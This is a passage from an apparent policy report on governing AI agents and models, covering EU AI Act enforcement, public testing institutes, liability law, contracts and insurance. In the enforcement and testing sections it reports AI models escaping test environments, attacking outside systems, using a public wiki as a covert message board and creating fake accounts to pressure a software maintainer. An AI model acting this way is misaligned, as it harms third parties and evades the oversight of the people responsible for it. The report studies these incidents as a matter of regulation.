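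An agent may also change after the vendor has assessed it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It advises providers to begin with a full inventory of what the agent does, which data and systems it uses, and whom it affects. This is sound advice, but the retailer could make the inventory out of date by connecting the agent to its payroll software. The vendor would then need to have the retailer report each new connection or limit which connections it allows.

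The retailer is better placed to notice such changes, and the Act requires it to monitor a high-risk system, but on the basis of instructions that the vendor wrote beforehand. If the instructions tell staff to check the rankings, staff may never look in the archive folder. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that companies have to keep refining risk management for agents while they are in use. Article 26 would fit agents better if deployers also had to report behaviour that the instructions did not mention.

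Sometimes a model has no separate deployer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cites OpenAI's report, which found that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. The EU's duties for model developers generally begin when a company places a model on the market. The European Commission also counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as uses that are essential to a product for customers or that affect people's rights in the EU. It is less clear whether a model used only for research counts, though Andrš argues that companies cannot assume it doesn't.

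In such a case, no vendor or retailer could have intervened, so only a duty on the developer would have any effect. California's law addresses this more clearly, by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

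## What regulators and public testing bodies can do

AI laws put most duties on companies and leave public bodies to check that the companies comply. Public bodies can also act directly, for example by testing models in their own laboratories or protecting networks that criminals might use the models to attack.

| Measure | What the public body does | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Asks a developer for documents and studies them | The developer answers honestly |
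| Test models | Runs tests or appoints experts to run them | Somebody acts on the results |
| Set standards | Defines what counts as safe enough | Companies follow the standard |
| Order changes | Tells a developer to reduce a risk | The developer finds a fix that works |
| Restrict sale | Keeps a model off the market or has it recalled | Deployers find a replacement |
| Fine | Penalises a breach | Companies expect to be caught next time |
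| Prepare society | Protects public networks and services | Private operators do the same |

Preparing society is the only measure in the table that can still reduce harm when a developer's safeguards have failed or the developer is beyond the law's reach.

### An EU case from first request to fine

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

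Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The Commission can then send a formal request for information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may write the reply, but the developer remains responsible for it. If the developer ignores the request, the Commission can send another and then fine the developer for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

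Documents may not be enough to assess a model, so the European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Commission test the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access that can include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of these tests. Otherwise the developer could see the testers' questions and train the model to do well on them.

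When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or money with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. Developers employ or pay many of the few people who know how to test the most advanced models, so the Commission may have to choose between independence and experience.

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission, if it finds a problem, to request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The developer can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make these binding and take no further action.

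The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a case for a fine. To do so, it must provisionally find that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing. It can see the documents mentioned in the findings, but normally only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the parts that contain other companies' secrets. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case, but can reopen it if the developer breaks its commitments or turns out to have supplied misleading information. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*,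 the Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and its investigation interrupts that period.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the grounds for a fine. A developer must have intentionally or negligently broken the Act's rules, failed to answer a request properly, failed to carry out a requested measure, or refused access to its model. The maximum is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with sales of €50 million could in theory lose 30% of them.

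A developer that hides evidence risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks a safety rule. If the maximum fine for hiding evidence were lower, a company with a serious problem to hide might find it cheaper to stay silent.

### The first requests and what followed

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complicated than that title suggests. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

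Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The safety questions did not go to every developer, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them.

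OpenAI and Anthropic both reported serious incidents. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In early September OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say when OpenAI reported the Graz incident, although the Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it could recall models in extreme cases.

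OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that both had received requests, as had several Chinese companies (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

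Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers began, the Commission had threatened recalls but had not announced a fine or an order against either company.

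The cases may depend on the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both companies' summer incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office may have to wait until a company puts a model on the market before acting, even if the model has already broken into somebody else's computers.

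### Staff and standards

According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That is a small team to study replies, test models and investigate incidents at all the leading developers.

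The AI Office does have help from two other bodies. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on evaluations. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting in October on incidents in which developers lost control of their models. But most members work in universities, so they are unlikely to have time to run an investigation day to day.

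Technical standards would reduce the work by setting out what companies and officials need to check. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems, but they missed two deadlines and by October 2026 had published only one, on quality management. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models and instead points developers to the voluntary code of practice. The law presumes that a company following an official standard complies with the matching rules, but it makes no such presumption for a company following the code. The AI Office therefore has to judge more of each developer's safety work itself, and it has few staff who can do this.

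The groups behind an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as how much computing a developer used and what its safety tests found. These groups campaign for strict enforcement, but companies that dislike the rules would also benefit if officials could tell honest reports from false ones.

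### Public testing in Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST, the US standards agency. Both test how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, and how easily testers can get past its safeguards. The UK institute also studies whether models might evade human control, and CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones.

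The institutes rely on agreements with developers to test closed models. In August 2024 the American institute, under an earlier name, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Neither government set up its institute with legal power to demand a model, delay a release or fine a developer. The institutes can test an open-weight model, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, without an agreement.

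A developer may be more willing to show an unfinished model to testers who cannot punish the company, and the two teams can work together to fix problems. But the developer can decide which version the testers see, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. An institute that depends on the developer's willingness to give access may hesitate to publish a harsh result shortly before it needs to test the next model.

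The US government has stronger powers than CAISI's, but other agencies hold them. For example, the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect before tests showed that other models could produce the same exploit. CAISI's technical advice is most useful before such an order is issued, but no agency is required to wait for it.

Public testing can also create risks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Its staff then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the model did not attack less often. The developer learned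 something important about its model, but the institute had exposed a stranger to an attack, so public testers need secure test environments as much as developers do.

### When the company controls the evidence

METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access to internal data when it studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up.

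That may be a good reason, since a published guide to faster AI development could make the risks harder to manage. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference. They have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see. METR depended on Anthropic for access and had no legal power to demand anything the company withheld.

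METR could still disagree in public, and it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in a US securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may or may not have influenced the decision, but it gave investors and officials a second account to compare with the company's.

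A regulator with legal access could close part of this gap. The EU's procedural rules let the Commission obtain trade secrets for a case and generally forbid it to disclose them. The Commission could therefore examine the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted and report whether that evidence supported the company's conclusions, without giving competitors the details. The public would have to trust the regulator, which might understand the evidence less well than METR does.

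### One AI regulator or many sector regulators

In its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government decided against creating a new AI regulator. It left AI to existing bodies, such as the MHRA for medical devices and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for finance, because they know the settings in which people use it. The same model can suggest a recipe or a dose of morphine, and a medicines regulator can judge much better than a general AI regulator how accurate the dose has to be. Sector regulators already have inspectors, legal powers, and years of experience with the companies they oversee. The FCA, for example, can hold a senior manager at a bank personally responsible for failures in that manager's area, whether or not AI was involved.

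The main objection to relying on these regulators is that they usually cannot require changes to the model itself. If an AI scribe counted as a medical device, the MHRA could order its vendor to stop it confusing drug names. The vendor could add checks but might be unable to retrain the model, and the MHRA could not order the model's developer to do so, because the developer does not sell a medical device. Five regulators could also ask the same developer about the same fault, or each could assume that another had done so.

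| Problem | Sector regulator | Central AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| An AI scribe writes down the wrong drug | Can judge the danger to patients and act against the vendor or hospital | Can ask the developer why the model confuses drug names |
| A bank's chatbot misleads borrowers | Knows what the bank owes its customers and can penalise it | Would need the financial regulator's help to judge the advice |
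| A model breaks out of a test environment | Has no product in its sector to inspect | Can demand an explanation and access to the model |

Some uses also fall into gaps between regulators. The MHRA does not regulate the simplest AI scribes, and Britain has no regulator dedicated to recruitment. In its 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the government acknowledged that the most capable general-purpose models cut across regulators' remits. The AI Security Institute can tell a sector regulator what it knows about a model, but it cannot make the developer change anything.

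British financial regulation offers a partial solution. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The financial regulators can then set rules for that supplier and demand information from it directly. If enough banks came to depend on one model, the Treasury could in principle designate its developer. But the rules are meant to prevent disruption to the whole system, so they would be little help against a model that gave a few thousand borrowers bad advice.

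The EU combines the two approaches. The AI Office oversees the models, while national authorities, including existing product and financial regulators, oversee most of the systems built on them. This can work well if the authorities share what they learn. For example, a medicines regulator might receive reports of wrong drug names from hospitals that use four different AI scribes. It should be able to ask the AI Office whether all four run on the same model, and the AI Office should be able to question the developer.

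### Moving networks to safer cryptography

Governments also have to prepare for attacks that developers don't prevent. According to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, information about a serious software flaw can sell for more than €1 million on the grey market, but AI can find ways to exploit flaws in minutes or hours at a fraction of that cost. Organisations can usually fix a single flaw with an update, but replacing the encryption methods that protect their communications is much harder.

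On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which NIST selected for their resistance to attacks by future quantum computers.

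Governments had begun to respond before the announcement. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The British agency too saw no immediate threat.

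The companies did some of the work themselves by withholding the methods and bringing forward their own moves to the new standards, both to the first half of 2027. But if two laboratories found weaknesses separately, others may find them too, and might not keep them secret. Lasting protection requires replacing the vulnerable algorithms everywhere, including in banks, hospitals and power grids. Both ends of a connection have to support the new algorithms, so an organisation that moves early still depends on its partners and suppliers. A government can require the change in its own networks, refuse to buy equipment that doesn't support the new algorithms, and set deadlines for essential services. It can also check a secret discovery and vouch for it without showing attackers how it works.

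This response depended on many years of public work. NIST began its search for post-quantum algorithms in 2016 and published the first final standards in 2024, so network operators had standards to move to. The new standards need checking too. On 30 November Anthropic published a new attack on some problems in lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind two of NIST's main post-quantum standards. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break those two standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in the two standards.

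Even with a government in charge, the change will be slow. In 2025, Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organisations to finish by 2035, which now seems to allow too much time. Moving faster will not protect messages that an attacker has already copied and can decrypt later. Secrecy also makes the work harder to plan. A hospital with hundreds of old devices cannot easily decide which to replace first if nobody will tell it which algorithm is weak.

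## How liability and contracts shift the cost of harm

If regulation fails and an AI scribe's wrong drug name injures a patient, liability law determines whom the patient can sue. Contracts and insurance may then shift the cost to another company. Safety depends partly on whether whoever ultimately pays can prevent such errors.

### Three liability rules

Under negligence law, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the damage. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that US courts treat a breach of safety law or common industry practice as strong evidence of carelessness. A developer therefore has a reason to run the tests its competitors run, and a hospital has a reason to train doctors and check samples of notes. Complying with regulations is usually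 not a complete defence, so both may need to do more than the regulator requires. But if both took reasonable care, the patient gets no compensation, and neither gains much from inventing a precaution nobody else uses.

Under strict product liability, the injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The developer or vendor therefore gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even one that is new to the industry. A hospital that only uses the product did not make it, so this rule gives the hospital little reason to check the notes.

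Under joint and several liability, the injured person must prove that each company they want to collect from is liable for the same damage, but doesn't have to prove how much each contributed. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and finds the vendor 70% responsible and the developer 30%, but the vendor has only $100,000. The patient can collect the other $900,000 from the developer. If each company owed only its own share, the developer would pay $300,000 and the patient would lose $600,000. Joint and several liability gives a rich developer a reason to care whether its customers are competent and insured, though it may also lead the developer to turn small vendors away.

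### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's current product liability rules date from 1985. New rules will cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless they are substantially modified, which makes them new products. A software update can count as a substantial modification.

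If a scribe in an EU hospital injured a patient, the patient could sue several companies.

| Party | Can the patient sue it under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Vendor that builds the scribe | Yes, as the manufacturer |
| Company that sells the scribe under its own brand | Yes, as if it had made the scribe |
| Model developer | Yes, if its model is a defective component that made the scribe defective |
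| Importer, or the manufacturer's EU representative | Yes, if the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Distributor | Only if there is no identifiable EU company to sue and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month |
| Company that substantially modifies the scribe and then supplies it | Yes, except for faults in parts it did not affect |
| Hospital that uses the scribe as supplied | No, though national negligence law may apply |

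The vendor and the developer can be jointly and severally liable. The vendor cannot reduce what it owes the patient on the grounds that a doctor signed the note, and a warning to check every note does not make a defective scribe safe. But the patient has to show that the scribe was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and a single wrong word might not convince a court of that.

Patients can rarely find out how a model works, so the directive helps them obtain evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, while protecting its trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult,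 the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A breach of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems could also support a presumption of defect, but the Digital Omnibus has postponed most of those rules.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they released the product, unless it came from software or updates within their control. This exception closes a loophole for AI companies, which keep changing their models after release. Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. AI companies may rely on it often, because researchers cannot fully explain how large models behave. According to the directive's preamble, however, a company that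 designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A model developer can avoid liability if the defect came from the vendor's design of the scribe.

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of non-professional data. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. The injured patient could claim, but a shop whose refund agent paid a thief $900 could not, and neither could a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool. The applicant would have to use discrimination law, as the claimants in the US case Mobley v. Workday have done. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their bank login details would bear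 any losses. The directive would not cover those losses either.

It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a vendor builds such a model into a scribe, the patient can sue the vendor but not the model's developer. A developer that publishes weights to attract paying customers may find it harder to claim this exemption.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover some of these gaps, but withdrew it in 2025. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) write in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that it would have introduced a presumption of fault for operators of AI over a broad range of damage. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that the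 centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly imposes duties and fines, and a fine does not compensate the shop or the applicant.

### Where courts have placed responsibility

The best-known decision against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada later refused a partial refund.

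Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

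This was a small claim, and the decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a foundation model. The tribunal did not consider whether a supplier shared the blame. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but did not submit them, so the tribunal did not decide whether different terms could have protected it.

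Character.AI built its companion chatbots and offered them directly to the public, so it was both developer and deployer. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This was significant because van der Merwe and colleagues had written a year earlier that US courts usually did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. The ruling only allowed Garcia to try to prove her case, and the parties later settled (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), so no jury decided whether a defect caused the death.

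Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. Several other families had also sued it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its failure partly on possible litigation costs and high running costs. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and that Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for its assets. If $20 million were all the money available and every creditor ranked equally, each would get at most 40 cents on the dollar. Bankruptcy also normally pauses lawsuits against the company. Families with unresolved claims may therefore recover little from it even if their claims are valid, which is one reason to sue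 a richer company such as Google as well.

OpenAI also offers its own models directly to the public. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued it in California in August 2025, and the family of Zane Shamblin sued in November. Both families allege that ChatGPT contributed to their son's suicide. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, places these suits in the first major batch of tort cases about foundation models, citing the families' complaints rather than rulings. In response to the Raines, OpenAI denied causing the death and argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing its safeguards. This argument is an important test of whether usage policies can limit a developer's liability, because a company that can foresee teenagers breaking its rules may need to take other precautions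 as well.

A newer case does involve a deployer as well as a developer. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple are suing Google over the effect of its Gemini chatbot on their 13-year-old daughter, who used it on a school-issued laptop. Google designed the chatbot, but a school can usually control which tools its pupils can open, so the court may have to consider what harm Google and the school could each have prevented.

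### How contracts move the bill

Companies use three main kinds of contract term to shift these costs. A usage policy limits what customers may do with a model, and a developer can cite a breach to refuse responsibility. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses from certain claims. A liability cap limits how much one company can recover from another, often to the fees it paid in the previous year.

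In a hypothetical example, a hospital pays a scribe vendor $100,000 a year, and the vendor pays the model's developer $50,000. Each contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. A flaw in the model then injures a patient, and a court orders the hospital to pay $2 million in compensation.

| Company | What it pays out | What it recovers | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $2 million to the patient | $100,000 from the vendor | $1.9 million |
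| Vendor | $100,000 to the hospital | $50,000 from the developer | $50,000 |
| Developer | $50,000 to the vendor | Nothing | $50,000 |

The hospital bears 95% of the cost of a flaw it could not see or repair. The developer, which may be the least-cost avoider, bears 2.5% and has little financial reason to fix the flaw. A small hospital might accept these terms because every supplier offers something similar. In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a report on a discussion in Singapore, Norhashim says customers with few alternatives may face "take it or leave it" contracts, sometimes for a product supplied "as is". Banks, which are in a stronger position, negotiate specific terms with developers, partly because the law holds them directly responsible for failures in their AI systems.

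The law limits how far contracts can shift liability. Under the EU directive, no contract can reduce what the manufacturer owes an injured person. In the example, the patient could sue the developer directly for the full $2 million, though the developer might then recover the money from the vendor through an indemnity, if national law allowed it. The directive expressly lets a very small or small software company agree with its customer that the customer will not seek repayment from it. It has no such provision for large developers, so courts may have to decide whether their liability caps are enforceable. In Britain and Singapore, a business cannot exclude by contract its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

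Contracts can also shift costs to the party that controls the risk. Norhashim notes that some developers indemnify customers against claims that a model infringes intellectual property. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise encourages customers to use the software and commits Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement. This kind of promise suits copyright risk because the developer chooses the training data. Promising to pay for every medical error would be much riskier for the developer, since the cost would also depend on how carefully each hospital used the model.

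### What insurers cover and exclude

A hospital's existing insurance may cover a doctor who carelessly relies on an AI scribe, as it covers other medical mistakes. But insurers have begun to exclude AI more explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove coverage for generative AI claims from general business liability policies. A small shop could have such a clause without realising that it affects its chatbot.

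Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for certain claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. For example, a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% and a customer sued over a resulting error. An error might not qualify if the chatbot were still 95% accurate. A deployer therefore has to measure a system's accuracy before it can insure against a decline, which is a useful incentive to test.

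Insurance can weaken incentives too, because an insured company has less reason to prevent losses. Insurers can counter this by charging careless customers more or requiring precautions. Norhashim points out that insurance works best with good information about the risks. For AI, insurers have few past claims to study, and a new model may behave differently from the one behind those claims. A single flaw could also affect thousands of insured companies at once, whereas most car accidents happen independently.

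### When making the operator pay helps

De Chiara and colleagues used a mathematical model to study whether the developer or the operator of an AI system should pay for its errors. The operator is an expert, such as a doctor, who chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one that may harm the patient. The AI system recommends one of the two. With probability *ρ* it is reliable and its advice is correct. Otherwise its advice is correct half the time, so overall it is correct with probability (1 + *ρ*)/2. If *ρ* is 0.8, the advice is correct 90% of the time.

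The developer can spend money to raise *ρ*, but the doctor cannot see how much it has spent. The doctor can check the advice, which takes time and effort, and she also wants to avoid harming patients to protect her reputation.

If a doctor who uses an AI system is liable for harm, she has the right incentives to decide when to use it and whether to check it, but the developer has no reason to improve it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor can pass the blame to it and may check less. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the operator, here the doctor, liable can be the better choice only if it leads the operator to monitor the system.

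A simpler example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an undetected error costs €10,000, and a check costs €20 of a doctor's time and catches 80% of errors. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, each check prevents €80 of expected harm, so a liable doctor will check. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, a check prevents only €16 of expected harm, and the doctor will stop. If she remains liable, the advice goes unchecked and the developer has no reason to reduce the remaining errors. The best rule may therefore shift from operator liability to developer liability as AI improves.

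A more accurate system can lead operators to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile. If people become better at checking, the developer may respond by making the system less accurate than it should be. Developer liability can also reduce the use of AI, because an expert who expects to check too little may worry about her reputation.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable unless the operator failed to supervise the system. This further narrows the case for operator liability, which then applies mostly to operators who care little about their reputation. But a court would need to know whether a doctor had checked a note or only clicked "approve".

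The model is theoretical, not a test on real companies, and it assumes that operators understand the risks of the systems they use. But hospitals often lack a reliable error rate for these systems, and the radiologists in the mammography experiment accepted many wrong suggestions. Liability might make such operators spend more time checking without catching many more errors, which would strengthen the case for developer liability.

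### Can negligence law make AI safer?

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers of foundation models, although many legal scholars prefer stricter rules. Negligence can cover situations that product liability may miss, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model that a company uses only internally. For example, when OpenAI's research models broke into Hugging Face's systems, no customer had bought a defective product. Courts can also consider benefits that the developer cannot charge for under negligence. Under strict liability, a developer might withhold a model that would help many researchers, because it would have to pay for every misuse but receive only a fraction of the benefit.

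Claimants struggle most to prove what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan proposes that if a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, such as hacking into a bank account, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. He also wants courts to allow claims for purely financial or emotional harm when a model's behavior resembles serious human wrongdoing. Both changes would move negligence closer to strict liability, but a developer could still defend itself by showing that it was careful.

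Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar, doubt that liability and insurance will do much to make AI safer. They draw on experience with cyberattacks, where insurers often had too little data to know which precautions worked, although many people had expected them to make their customers more secure. Fear of lawsuits also led companies to put lawyers in charge of investigating attacks, which left fewer written findings to help prevent later attacks.

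Ramakrishnan shares part of this concern. He warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially worrying because society relies on developers to find those risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a fraud victim may never learn that an AI system was involved, and that most viable claims settle before a court can clarify the law. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, and Character.AI's bankruptcy is a small example of this limit.

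The experience with cyberattacks weakens the case for relying on lawsuits to prevent harm more than the case for using them to compensate victims. A seriously injured patient needs money whether or not the lawsuit makes the next model safer. To prevent harm, Ramakrishnan wants governments or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt. These checks would also make it harder for developers to protect themselves in court by not looking for problems.

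## How a safety rule for one party changes what the other does

If the law requires a scribe vendor to meet a safety standard, the developer of the underlying model may do less about safety itself, and the finished scribe could end up less safe than without the law. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, show how this could happen using game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. They also find that a rule covering both companies can make the product safer and both companies more profitable. These results describe an imaginary market and do not measure the effect of any real law.

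### The game

The players are a developer that trains a general model and a specialist that adapts it for one market, as the scribe vendor does. The simplest version of the game, in their 2025 preprint of the same title, describes safety with a single number. The developer moves first and sets the model's safety level, *b*₀. The specialist then raises that level or leaves it unchanged, and the result, *b*₁, is the safety level of the finished product.

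Buyers pay more for a safer product, so the product earns *r* for each unit of safety. The developer receives a share *d* of this revenue and the specialist receives the rest. Each company pays for its own safety work, and doubling the work quadruples its cost. The numbers *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how expensive the work is for each company.

- Developer's profit: *U*(G) = *d·r·b*₁ − *c*₀·*b*₀²
- Specialist's profit: *U*(D) = (1 − *d*)·*r·b*₁ − *c*₁·(*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

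Before the game starts, a regulator can set a minimum level, or floor, for *b*₀, *b*₁ or both. Either company can walk away if complying would lose it money, and then neither earns anything.

### What the companies do without a rule

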